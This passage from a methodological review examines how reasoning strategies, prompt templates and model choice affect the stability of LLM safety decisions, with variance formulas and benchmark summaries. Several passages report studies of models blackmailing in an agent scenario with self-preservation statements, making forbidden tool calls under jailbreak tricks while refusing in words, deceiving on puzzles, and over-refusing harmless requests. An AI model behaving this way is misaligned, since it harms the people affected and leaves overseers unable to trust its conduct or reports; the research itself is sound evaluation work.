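Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, describe the older strategies in a common notation. In direct answering, the model samples its answer y straight from the prompt x. In chain-of-thought prompting, it first samples intermediate thoughts z₁ to zₙ, each of which depends on the prompt and the thoughts before it:

Direct answer: y ~ P(y | x)

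Chain-of-thought: z₁…zₙ ~ P(z₁…zₙ | x), then y ~ P(y | x, z₁…zₙ)

The model usually writes its reasoning chain and answer as a single text in one call, and the template only needs an instruction such as "think step by step".

Voting over several chains, also called self-consistency, repeats this procedure k times with the same prompt. A program discards the reasoning, counts the answers and returns the most frequent one. Counting works only when there are few possible answers, so a judge must first label free-text responses. The temperature must be above zero because greedy decoding would produce k nearly identical chains.

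Built-in thinking resembles chain-of-thought, but the model is trained to produce the trace, so the template doesn't need to ask for it. Some developers let users turn thinking off or adjust the amount, and some hide the trace. The trace's length varies from run to run, so a pilot needs a rule for runs that never finish. Ri and colleagues capped traces at 16,384 tokens and forced a response from any run that reached the cap, which happened in at most 0.88% of cases.

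| Strategy | Model calls per decision | Where randomness enters |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 1 | The tokens that state the choice |
| Chain-of-thought | Usually 1 | Every token of the chain, then the choice |
| Vote over k chains | k | Every token of each chain, then each choice |
| Tree-of-thought | Several to hundreds | Proposed steps, their scores and the final choice |
| Built-in thinking | 1 | Every token of the trace, then the response |

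### A tree-of-thought search

Tree-of-thought treats reasoning as a search through partial solutions. The model proposes several next steps, further calls score the results, and ordinary software decides which ones to keep. Yao and colleagues demonstrated it on the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. With the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, a search can go as follows:

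1. Propose: the model lists possible first equations. One is 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. Another is 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13.
2. Score: the model rates each set of remaining numbers three times as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", after trying a few combinations or noticing that the numbers are too large or too small.
3. Prune: the program keeps the five sets with the best ratings. If the ratings are accurate, it keeps 4, 4 and 10 and drops 10, 13 and 13, which cannot make 24.
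4. Repeat: from 4, 4 and 10, the model proposes 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6. After another round of scoring and pruning, it proposes 4 × 6 = 24.

If each proposal call returned eight equations, this search would take 1 + 5 + 5 = 11 proposal calls and 3 × (8 + 40 + 40) = 264 ratings.

Yao and colleagues tested tree-of-thought on 100 hard games with GPT-4. It solved 74% of them, while a single chain solved 4% and a vote over 100 chains solved 9%. At least one of the 100 chains was correct in 49% of the games, so voting often discarded a right answer because it was not the most common one. Tree-of-thought generated about as many tokens as 100 chains.

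A scorer can check a proposed equation by arithmetic, but it has no comparable check for a line of reasoning about the plant. In the earlier example with three possible openings, the most likely opening leads to CONTINUE nine times in ten, and the other two each lead to HALT nine times in ten. A single chain therefore halts with probability 0.58, and the within-prompt variance is 0.244. If a tree search proposes all three openings and the scorer always prefers one that usually leads to HALT, the probability of halting rises to 0.9 and the variance falls to 0.09. If the scorer always prefers the opening that usually leads to CONTINUE, the probability of halting falls to 0.1 and the variance is again 0.09. The search makes decisions steadier in both cases, but the scoring prompt determines which decision it usually gives.

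Screening medical articles resembles a safety decision more than the Game of 24 does, because each article receives a yes or a no. In *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification*, Proboszcz and Cichosz (2026) had four open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters decide from an abstract whether an article belonged in a review of a drug class. In their tree search, the model first listed relevant phrases and then classified the article. A separate call rated the output of each step from 0 to 5. The program repeated any step rated below 3, and after three failures it went back to the previous step.

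Proboszcz and Cichosz measured accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect labels and about 0 for guesses. Averaged over 15 drug topics, it was 0.155 for tree-of-thought, 0.171 for direct answers, and 0.188 and 0.181 for two versions of chain-of-thought. The extra calls in tree-of-thought brought no gain in accuracy, but the methods also differed in other ways. Tree-of-thought sampled at a temperature of 0.8, while the other methods used no random sampling, and the direct answers used a different prompt. They also did not measure how often repeated tree-of-thought runs return the same label, so their results don't show how the method affects stability.

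### Variation between chains and after a chain

When a model reasons before deciding, its decisions can vary because the chains differ, or because the same chain can still end in either choice. Let q be the probability of HALT once a particular chain is complete. The average of q over all chains is p, the ordinary decision probability. The law of total variance splits the within-prompt variance into two parts:

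p(1−p) = Var(q) + E[q(1−q)]

Var(q) is the between-chain variance, which measures how far chains differ in the decision they favour. E[q(1−q)] is the after-chain variance, the average variation that remains once the chain is fixed. If we treat each opening in the three-opening example as a whole chain, q is 0.1 for 40% of chains and 0.9 for 60%. The between-chain variance is then 0.4 × (0.1 − 0.58)² + 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.58)² = 0.154, and the after-chain variance is 0.09. The total is 0.244, so differences between chains account for 63% of the variation.

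Researchers can estimate the split by generating m chains and sampling n answers from the end of each. The variance of the overall average is Var(q)/m + E[q(1−q)]/(mn). Sampling more answers per chain reduces only the second term. In the example, the standard error is 0.13 for ten chains with ten answers each and 0.05 for a hundred chains with one answer each, so extra answers from the same chain are a poor substitute for complete runs.

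The same reasoning applies at any point inside a chain. Researchers can cut a chain after its i-th sentence, generate the rest many times, and count how often it ends in HALT. Call that probability qᵢ. It starts at p, before the first sentence, and moves up or down as the text develops. At every point it equals the average of the values it could take after the next sentence, so the squared changes add up exactly:

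p(1−p) = Σ E[(qᵢ − qᵢ₋₁)²] + E[qₙ(1−qₙ)]

A sentence in the model's reasoning adds to the variance only to the extent that it changes the probability of the decision. A chain of thought may discuss both options at length and add almost nothing to the variance, or the decision may depend on one early remark about a faulty sensor.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) used this kind of resampling to find which sentences affect decisions. In one experiment, a small Qwen3 model read a résumé and decided whether to offer an interview. The researchers picked eight prompts on which the model was undecided, answering yes 46% of the time on average. They generated 500 chains of thought for each version of a prompt, resampled once from every sentence, and grouped similar sentences to average out the noise. Sentences that described the candidate as overqualified pushed the decision toward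 no, as did many that mentioned something irrelevant to the job, such as speaking two languages.

Another experiment used a scenario in which a model acting as an agent can blackmail someone by threatening to reveal an affair. For each of four reasoning models, the researchers took 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail and resampled 100 times from every sentence. The model often restates a deleted sentence's idea later, so deletion alone is not a good test. The researchers therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the chain, and compared the resulting decisions with the originals.

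Some chains contained statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These statements disappeared after about one to four rounds, and their absence barely changed the decision, although a researcher who read one chain might have concluded that the model blackmailed someone to survive. Sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect. The experiment covers only chains that ended in blackmail, so it does not explain why other runs of the same prompt ended differently.

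Macar and colleagues also tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns into the model's chain of reasoning. Sentences they wrote themselves or copied from other chains had little effect on average, probably because they fitted the surrounding text badly and the model ignored or corrected them. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated at that point in the chain had much larger effects, and for some models and sentence types they eliminated blackmail. Hand-editing a chain can therefore make the reasoning seem less important to the decision than it is.

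### What a vote measures

Voting makes decisions steadier because the majority of several chains varies less than any one of them. However, it replaces the decision probability with the probability that most of k chains end in a given choice, which follows from the majority-label formula. The results below assume that reasoning does not change the plant model's halt probabilities.

| Template | P(HALT), one chain | P(HALT), vote of 5 | P(HALT), vote of 25 |
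|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.9997 | above 0.9999 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.9996 |
| C | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

Under template C, the variance of the final decision falls from 0.236 for one chain to 0.203 for a vote of five and 0.097 for a vote of 25. Voting does not change the model, so each chain still has a 38% chance of ending in CONTINUE.

A vote moves every probability away from 0.5, toward the more common choice. If one template has a P(HALT) of 0.55 and another 0.45, a vote of 25 moves them to 0.69 and 0.31, widening the gap from 10 to 39 percentage points. The gap between templates B and C grows from 18 points to 23 with a vote of five, but shrinks to 11 with a vote of 25. Results on how much templates matter therefore apply only to the vote size used.

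The effect on rare failures is even larger. Under template A, one chain in 33 ends in CONTINUE, but only about one in 3,900 five-chain votes does. The lower rate applies if the plant's operator will also take a five-chain vote before every decision. If the operator will run the model only once per decision, a pilot based on votes understates the risk by a factor of more than 100.

Researchers who save the answer from every chain can calculate both probabilities from the same data. Sixteen HALTs in 25 chains give an estimated HALT probability of 0.64 for a single run, whereas a record of the winning choice would show only one HALT. For agents, the vote has to take place before any chain acts, because a later vote can't undo an action such as buying shares on an illegal tip. Otherwise, each chain needs its own copy of the simulated environment.

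### How much thinking changes refusals

Ri and colleagues tested whether thinking affects refusals in four open-weight reasoning models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. They used 2,500 harmful requests and several thousand harmless ones, most of which were chosen because they look harmful. They first trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to test how well the final decision can be predicted from the model's internal state at the first token of the thinking trace, before the model has written any visible reasoning.

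The probe's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen refusal higher than a randomly chosen compliance, so guessing would give 0.5. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliances, was between 76% and 88%. A similar classifier that saw only the text of the first token did little better than chance, so the information was in the internal state rather than the token's text.

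A probe can predict decisions well across prompts if most requests are clear cases that a model nearly always refuses or nearly always answers, even if the decision on other prompts varies between runs. On a single prompt, every run starts from almost the same internal state, so the probe has little information to distinguish the runs. Under template C, the best it could do is predict HALT every time, which would be correct in 62% of runs.

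In a second experiment, Ri and colleagues generated eight thinking traces per prompt and truncated each one to its first 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. They sampled eight final responses from each partial trace and calculated the refusal rate q. Their continuation variance, the average of 4q(1−q), was below 0.2 for every model after the first 20% of the trace and fell further as the partial traces got longer. After correcting for the small sample of eight responses, a variance below 0.2 means that two responses from the same partial trace disagree at most about 11% of the time.

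Continuation variance corresponds to the after-chain variance with an earlier cut, and it leaves out differences between chains. Suppose that all of the plant model's chains commit to a decision within the first fifth of their length, 62% to HALT and 38% to CONTINUE. The continuation variance is then zero, while the within-prompt variance is 0.236, the same as under template C. The result therefore supports the claim that decisions form early in a trace, but it doesn't show that separate runs will agree.

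Ri and colleagues also compared 32 runs of each prompt without thinking to 32 with thinking. Depending on the model and the type of request, between 70% and 97% of prompts kept the same majority label. Chance alone would produce some of the changes. For example, a prompt that the model refuses exactly half the time in both settings would change its majority label in 49% of such comparisons.

Thinking did not consistently help the models tell harmful requests from harmless ones. With thinking on, three of the four models tended to comply more often with both kinds of request, while the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, tended to refuse both more often. Forcing the models to think past their natural stopping point made little further difference.

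Much of the apparent deliberation in the reasoning traces had no measurable effect on the decision. Ri and colleagues had three other models label each sentence of a trace as leaning toward refusal, leaning toward compliance or neutral, and looked for changes of direction. Between 15% and 34% of traces contained at least one. They then sampled 100 responses from the text before each change and 100 from the text after it. Between 71% and 92% of the changes did not significantly alter the refusal rate, and about three quarters occurred when it was already at most 5% or at least 95%. With 100 responses on each side, the test would miss many shifts of less than about 10 percentage points when the refusal rate is near 50%. The changes that did significantly alter the rate nearly always moved it in the direction the text suggested.

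A short safety reminder had a much larger effect than most of the models' own changes of direction. When the trace began with "Let's think about safety first", Olmo-3-7B-Think complied with 31% of harmful requests instead of 71%, but refused 49% of harmless ones instead of 21%. A researcher who adds such a line during a pilot may get steadier refusals because the model refuses more requests, both harmful and harmless.

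### Agreement between complete runs

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, compared complete runs, so their measure includes the variation between reasoning chains. They restarted tool-using agents many times from the same saved point in simulated tasks such as banking and travel booking. They recorded a binary safety outcome for each run and calculated how often two runs of the same task had the same outcome.

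Without thinking, two runs of the same prompt agreed in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and the set of tasks. With thinking, they agreed in 65% to 94%. Two runs disagree with probability 2p(1−p), which is twice the within-prompt variance, so that variance averaged 0.005 to 0.05 without thinking and 0.03 to 0.175 with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash was an exception, with runs agreeing in 77% of cases without thinking and 81% with it, so thinking does not always make an agent less consistent.

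These results are compatible with those of Ri and colleagues. Suppose a model refuses a request in 98% of runs without thinking and 80% with thinking, and each chain of thought settles the decision early. The majority label stays the same and the continuation variance is near zero, yet agreement between two runs falls from 96% to 68%. The tasks also differ, since Ri and colleagues studied single responses to requests, while an agent's decision can depend on several steps, each with its own reasoning. Neither study establishes how much agreement would change with thinking on the other's tasks.

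Decisions can improve even as agreement falls. Suppose that the right choice in the plant case is HALT, and that a model always chooses to continue without thinking but chooses HALT in 80% of runs with thinking. Turning thinking on raises accuracy from zero to 80% but lowers agreement between pairs of runs from 100% to 68%. Anyone who used a pilot to choose the reasoning strategy by agreement alone would therefore switch thinking off.

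### Reasoning and sensitivity to wording

A reasoning strategy that varies more from run to run might still be less sensitive to the template. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, derived an upper limit on how far a change in the prompt can alter a model's internal state after K steps of reasoning:

change after K steps ≤ [Aγᴷ + C(1−γᴷ)/(1−γ)] × change in the prompt

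A measures the effect of the altered prompt at the first step, and C measures the effect of rereading it at each later step. The factor γ, which the paper assumes is below 1, is the share of an earlier difference that carries over to the next step. The paper concludes that longer reasoning reduces the effect of wording differences but can't eliminate it.

The formula does not establish either conclusion. The limit falls as the number of steps, K, grows only if A is greater than C/(1−γ). Under the paper's assumptions, A can't exceed C, so the limit rises as K grows. A limit above zero also doesn't prove that an effect remains, because the true effect could be smaller than the limit.

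The experiments give better support for the dampening effect. Wang and colleagues had models answer the same questions under many different prompts and measured how much the answers varied, with 0 meaning that all the answers were the same. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.37 on a mathematics test and 0.47 on difficult science questions. A version of that model with further training on long reasoning scored 0.16 and 0.37. It was also more accurate, especially at mathematics, and answers agree more when more of them are correct. Answers to moral dilemmas don't converge on a correct answer in the same way, so reasoning may do less to reduce sensitivity to wording there.

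By contrast, the earlier paper *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts* (Battle and Gollapudi, 2024) found that scores varied more across system messages when models used chain-of-thought. It tested 60 system messages on three models of that period, using 100 grade-school mathematics questions. The standard deviation of the scores across messages was 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points without chain-of-thought and 1.6 to 1.8 points with it. But the models answered only 7% to 16% of questions correctly without chain-of-thought, compared with 40% to 66% with it. Scores that close to zero have little room to vary, so the experiment is weak evidence that reasoning itself made the models more sensitive to the system message.

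### Prompting strategies on moral and safety tasks

*ProMoral-Bench* compares short and long reasoning procedures on the same moral and safety tasks. One of the longest, called Thought Experiment, has the model write questions about the case, answer them, draft three summaries of what is at stake, select the best one and then decide. It resembles a small tree search, because the model generates several candidates and keeps one. The table gives the accuracy of three 2025 models on short everyday dilemmas.

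| Strategy | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 94.6% | 93.7% | 92.6% |
| "Think step by step" | 94.8% | 91.6% | 92.2% |
| Five solved examples | 95.2% | 93.9% | 91.2% |
| Examples with short reasons | 95.9% | 91.1% | 91.5% |
| Plan, then decide | 96.0% | 89.5% | 92.8% |
| Answer, then self-correct | 89.9% | 72.7% | 78.9% |
| Thought Experiment | 90.0% | 82.0% | 72.4% |

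A simple instruction to think step by step changed accuracy by about two points at most. The two procedures that revised or compared drafts reduced accuracy for all three models. Thought Experiment used roughly 13,000 tokens per case, compared with 128 to 264 for a direct answer. *ProMoral-Bench* attributes the losses to drift, in which the model's output strays from the original question as the text gets longer, but this explanation is plausible rather than tested. The solved examples came from the same datasets as the test cases, which may have favoured the strategies that used them.

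The ranking of strategies changed on requests written to get around a model's safety training. GPT-4.1 complied with 16% of the harmful ones under Thought Experiment and 30% under the next best strategy. Claude Sonnet 4 had its lowest rate, 5%, when prompted to weigh the case against a list of values, but with that prompt it also refused 33% of harmless requests. A strategy chosen on everyday dilemmas could therefore work poorly for deciding which requests to refuse.

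Each figure comes from a single run per case at temperature zero. The benchmark can show that a strategy changed the decisions, but a researcher choosing a strategy for its stability would have to run the same cases repeatedly at the temperature planned for the main experiment.

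## How the choice of model affects stability

Choosing the model with the steadiest answers narrows the error margins for a given number of runs, but that model may consistently make the wrong choice. Larsen and Broadwater both found clear differences between models that answered the same prompts. Models can differ in how much their decisions vary from run to run, how much those decisions depend on wording, and how safe they are, and a model can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another.

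Suppose that halting is right in the plant case, and that three invented models have these probabilities of halting:

| Model | Template A | Template B | Template C | Average within-prompt variance | Average P(HALT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.020 | 0.02 |
| Y | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.026 | 0.67 |
| Z | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.80 |

Model X has the lowest variance, so it would be chosen in a pilot that ranked the models by variance. Its decisions barely change with the prompt's wording, but it almost never halts. Model Y's decisions vary little between runs of the same prompt, but template C reverses them. Model Z varies most from run to run and halts most often.

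### Steady but unsafe agents

*BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent models on 110 office tasks and ran each task five times. The requests were harmless, but carrying them out carelessly would do harm. For example, an agent that schedules a meeting about an employee's departure should keep the reason off a shared calendar. A run counted as safe if the agent took no harmful action, even if it stopped to ask the user for a decision.

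GPT-6 Astra was safe in all five runs on 72.7% of tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 on 37.3%, Gemini 3.8 Flash on 23.6% and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 9.1%. For the last two models, Li and colleagues also give the share of tasks with at least one safe run, which makes it possible to work out the flip rate:

| Outcome of five runs | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| All safe | 23.6% | 9.1% |
| Mixed (the flip rate) | 22.7% | 42.7% |
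| All unsafe | 53.6% | 48.2% |

Gemini's flip rate is about half of DeepSeek's and may also be lower than GPT-6 Astra's, which could be anything up to 27.3%. However, Gemini was unsafe in every run on more than half of the tasks.

The tasks are harder than ordinary office work because Li and colleagues kept only those that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, usually failed. GPT-5.6 Sol also judged the runs and agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 90% of those they checked. Because a model passes a task only if all five runs are judged safe, even a small error rate in judging can lower its score substantially. If a judge wrongly marked 5% of safe runs as unsafe, a model that never did anything harmful would pass only 77% of tasks.

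### Tool calls under different system messages

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested whether six models would make forbidden tool calls, such as retrieving confidential patient records. They wrote 42 scenarios across six regulated fields, and most of the scenarios used known tricks for getting around safety training. They ran each scenario under three versions of the system message. The neutral version described the model's role and tools, the safety version added an instruction to check that each action was authorized, and the tool-encouraging version told the model to call the relevant tools before responding. The table gives the safe rate, the percentage of runs in which the model attempted no forbidden call. Each figure comes from about 750 runs.

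| Model | Neutral | Safety | Tool-encouraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 |

Across the three messages, the safe rate varied by 21 percentage points for Claude and by 57 for GPT-5.2. These ranges are not between-template variance, because the messages give different instructions. A model that becomes more careful when told to check for authorization is doing what the operator wants. The drop in the safe rate from the neutral message to the tool-encouraging one is harder to defend, because encouraging a model to use tools does not authorize anyone to read patient records.

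Cartagena and Teixeira attribute most of Claude's lead to its avoiding tools. Under the neutral message, it made no tool calls in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one tool call, all six models had safe rates between 11% and 24%. This comparison leaves out every run in which a model refused outright, which is often the right response to a harmful request, so it doesn't show that the models are equally safe. But it suggests that Claude's high safe rate might not carry over to a job that requires constant tool use.

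A pilot that measures only stability could lead to choosing the least safe message for GPT-5.2. The average within-prompt variance can't exceed S(1−S), where S is the overall safe rate. This limit is 0.20 under the safety message and 0.13 under the tool-encouraging one, where the model breaks the rules so often that its decisions can vary less.

Each run also has to be labeled by the model's actions. Under the tool-encouraging message, GPT-5.2 had still attempted a forbidden call in 79% of the cases where it refused in words. A judge that read only the final text would have recorded those runs as refusals.

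### Personality questionnaires

In *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements* (AAAI 2026), Tosato, Helbling and colleagues tested whether larger models behave more consistently. They gave models questionnaires that asked them to rate statements about themselves from 1 to 5. Each model answered the questions in 250 random orders at temperature zero, with its earlier answers still in the conversation, so the variation mainly reflects question order rather than random sampling.

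Ratings varied less in larger models, but the standard deviation for a single question still exceeded 0.3 points in models with more than 400 billion parameters. A model that answers 4 nine times in ten and 5 once in ten has a standard deviation of 0.3. Rewording the questions made no clear difference to variability in models below 50 billion parameters but increased it in the four larger models.

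In a separate experiment at a temperature of 0.6, ratings varied more when models reasoned first, even though token probabilities generally showed less uncertainty about each rating after the reasoning. Different reasoning chains leading to different ratings would explain both results.

These results are only indirect evidence about decisions. A model's rating of its own agreeableness could move from 4 to 5 without changing any refusal, and its behavior can change while its ratings stay the same. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models playing characters with pronounced traits described themselves almost identically throughout long conversations, while observers' ratings of those characters fell. In *Personality Without Persons?* (2026), Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues question whether inventories designed for humans apply to language models at all.

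Larger models are not reliably more honest either. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models logic puzzles and looked for cases where a model answered a hard question wrongly but a simpler version of it correctly, in a pattern that favoured one kind of answer. They interpret this pattern as deception, and more capable models did not always show less of it.

### Reasoning and conversational models on risky choices

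Reasoning is associated with more stable decisions about gambles. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) had 20 models choose between two options, such as an 80% chance of winning 5,000 and a certain 3,500. They varied the order of the options, swapped gains for losses, asked for different kinds of explanation, and replaced the stated odds with a list of past payoffs. They ran each of the 324 versions ten times per model at a temperature of 1.

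The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models were nearly unaffected by option order, by the switch between gains and losses, or by the type of explanation requested, and they usually chose the option with the higher expected payoff. Conversational models were sensitive to all three changes. Training for mathematics seems to explain much of the difference. The general version of one small Qwen model fell into the conversational group, while its mathematical version fell into the reasoning group.

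Ge and colleagues also measured decisiveness, the share of runs that end in the more common choice, averaged over prompts. Reasoning models scored somewhat higher. With ten runs per prompt, this measure overstates the decisiveness of undecided models, because a model that chose at random would score about 0.62 instead of 0.5.

Reasoning steadied the gambling choices but not the questionnaire ratings, perhaps because arithmetic can settle which option is better in a gamble. An 80% chance of 5,000 is worth 4,000 on average, so every chain of reasoning that does the calculation correctly leads to the gamble. A model can't calculate in this way how agreeable it is, or whether one abnormal pressure reading justifies a shutdown. Ge and colleagues also used only three basic pairs of gambles.

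Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, found a similar pattern in newer models. They had the models choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (a made-up currency) and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. They repeated each choice 50 times at a temperature of 1 and estimated the sure amount at which each model was indifferent between the two. The table shows how much that amount varied between repeated runs, and how much it changed when the options switched places or when all the choices appeared together instead of separately.

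| Model | Standard deviation between runs | Shift from option order | Shift from joint presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.950 | 1.459 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0 | 0 |

Opus 5 is the least stable of the four models. The paper describes it as the most stable, but higher figures here mean more variation. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that models become steady when they simply maximize the expected number of tokens, and warn that details such as legal limits have surprisingly little effect on many of the newest models. Opus 5 chose more cautiously when the tokens belonged to a person, and the certain amount it would accept fell from 9.10 to 7.98. GPT-5.6 Sol's figure was 9.50 in both cases. Choosing the steadier model would therefore mean choosing one whose decisions don't depend on whose tokens are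 at risk.

Decisions can also be stable without calculation. In more realistic scenarios, choices hardly changed when the prompt attached a definite consequence to the bad outcome, such as the closure of a bridge. They changed more when the bad outcome was just a lower number and the model had to infer whether caution was appropriate. Stability on one gamble is also weak evidence of stability on larger ones. With dollars instead of tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at an expected value of $10, but at $10 million it would accept about 8% less than the expected value to avoid the gamble.

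### Repeated agent runs and model rankings

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, measured consistency in agents that searched documents to answer questions. Each of four models answered 200 questions ten times at a temperature of 0.7. Over ten runs of a question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced an average of 2.3 different action sequences, GPT-5 produced 2.4, Gemini 3 Pro 3.2 and Llama 3.1 70B 4.2. The models ranked in the same order on coding tasks, where Mehta measured variation in the number of steps. Two rankings of four models would match by chance one time in 24, so this is moderate evidence that consistency depends on the model and not just the task.

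Agents were 82% to 87% accurate on questions where they took at most two paths, compared with 41% to 65% where they took four or more. Part of this gap arises because hard questions produce both more errors and more variation. Claude, the steadiest model, took at most two paths on 61% of the questions it usually got wrong, compared with 25% for Llama. Repeating a run is therefore least likely to expose errors in Claude, the model that a stability pilot would choose.

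Single runs often rank the models in the wrong order. Mehta drew one run per question for each model, ranked the models by accuracy, and repeated this 10,000 times. The ranking differed from the one based on all runs 29.3% of the time. The full accuracies were 81.5%, 79.6%, 73.7% and 72.2%, so two pairs of models were less than two points apart and their order could easily reverse. The ranking would be wrong less often for models further apart in accuracy, and more often for a larger group of models with similar accuracies.

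Safety rankings can also change between evaluations. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes two evaluations of the same four model versions. In both, each version gave one greedily decoded response to each of 200 prompts. A version with additional reinforcement learning gave more unsafe responses than the baseline in one evaluation (20 versus 14) but fewer in the other.

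A model can also appear consistent because of a sampling setting. In Mehta's initial runs, Gemini 3 Pro appeared to be the most stable model, with identical action sequences in more than 99% of runs. However, the service did not fully apply the requested temperature unless the user also set top-p below 1. With top-p at 0.95, the sequences varied.

### Transferring a calibration to another model

The template that is most stable on one model may not be the most stable on another. In Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment, the tool-encouraging message raised DeepSeek's safe rate from 21% to 50% but lowered the rate of every other model. DeepSeek made fewer tool calls of all kinds under that message, for unknown reasons. Someone who ran a pilot only on DeepSeek would have chosen a message that made the other five models less safe.

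Work on prompts tuned for accuracy points the same way:

- In *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026), advice drawn from a model's own reasoning raised its accuracy by 3.5 percentage points on average, and advice from another model by 1.3.
- *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) moved tuned prompts between models in 49 pairings and found 31 gains, 16 losses and two cases without change.
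- In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), borrowed prompts lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4 points. They also changed about one answer in ten, far more than the average suggests.

These experiments show that a prompt's effect depends on the model, but they are indirect evidence about stability because none of them measured run-to-run variance.

A pilot on a cheaper substitute model can still reveal unclear instructions or a judge that misclassifies answers, but researchers have to use the deployed model to estimate the decision probabilities and choose the number of runs. Suppose a substitute halts 97% of the time under template A, so the researcher plans 45 runs for a margin of ±0.05. If the deployed model halts 80% of the time, those 45 runs give a margin of ±0.12.

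A new version of a model can make different decisions from the old one. Mikaelson and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 was far more averse to risk than Opus 5 and very often refused to choose. Requesting a dated version prevents the model from changing during an experiment, but the results then describe only that version. Before moving to a new version, researchers can run the pilot scenarios on both, alternating between them and using the same template and settings. About 190 runs on each version give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in P(HALT) from 0.97 to 0.90. If the decisions have changed, researchers also need to test the choice of template again.

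## Dividing a budget among scenarios, templates, judges and repeated runs

A researcher with a budget of 1,000 runs could run one prompt 1,000 times, or run 100 scenarios once under each of ten templates. The second plan usually gives a much better estimate of how a model decides in general, because repeating a prompt averages out only the variation among its runs. To reduce the error from differences between scenarios, templates and judges, the researcher has to sample more of them.

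### Runs within templates

Suppose a researcher wants the plant model's P(HALT) across all reasonable wordings, and treats templates A, B and C as a random sample of them. Their probabilities of 0.97, 0.80 and 0.62 give an estimated between-template variance, B, of 0.031. This is higher than the earlier figure of 0.020, which described only these three templates, because estimating the variance across all reasonable wordings requires dividing the sum of squared deviations by two instead of three. The mean within-prompt variance, W, is 0.142.

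If a template gets R runs, its observed share of HALTs differs from the average over all wordings for two reasons. The template has its own probability, which contributes B, and the R runs estimate that probability with error, which contributes W/R. Averaging over V independently chosen templates divides both parts by V:

Var(average) = B/V + W/(VR)

More runs per template shrink only the second term.

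| Templates | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.01 |

Ten runs under ten different templates estimate the general probability better than 1,000 runs of one template. With a single template, the standard error cannot fall below √0.031, or about 0.18.

### Adding scenarios

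The same reasoning applies to scenarios, and researchers worked it out for them first. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, objected that developers published benchmark scores without testing whether the differences were significant. Miller treated the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a larger population. Each question has its own average score x, and each answer varies around that average with variance σ². With n questions and K answers to each,

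Var(average) = [Var(x) + mean(σ²)/K] / n

To get an error bar, a researcher can average the K answers to each question, take the standard deviation of those n averages, and divide by √n, without estimating the two parts separately. Pooling all nK answers as if they were independent gives the wrong error bar, because answers to the same question resemble each other.

In Miller's worked example, the probability of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, so Var(x) is 1/12 and the mean of σ² is 1/6. Compared with one answer per question, two answers reduce the variance of the average by a third, and four reduce it by half. The reduction cannot exceed two thirds, however many answers are used.

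Lowering the temperature is not a substitute for repeated answers. At temperature zero, every question in this example that the model usually gets right scores 1 and every other question scores 0. This removes the variance between answers to the same question but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. With one answer per question, the total variance is 1/4 at either temperature, but at temperature zero more answers per question do not reduce it.

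Scenarios and templates can be combined in a crossed design, in which each of N scenarios appears under each of V templates with R runs:

Var(average) = S/N + B/V + I/(NV) + W/(NVR)

S is the variance between scenarios. I is the interaction variance, which is large when a template raises the probability of halting in some scenarios and lowers it in others. The table shows five ways to divide 1,000 runs, using invented values for a model that halts 80% of the time on average: S = 0.050, B = 0.004, I = 0.016 and W = 0.090.

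| Scenarios | Templates | Runs of each combination | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 100 | 0.103 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 0.069 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.064 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.032 |
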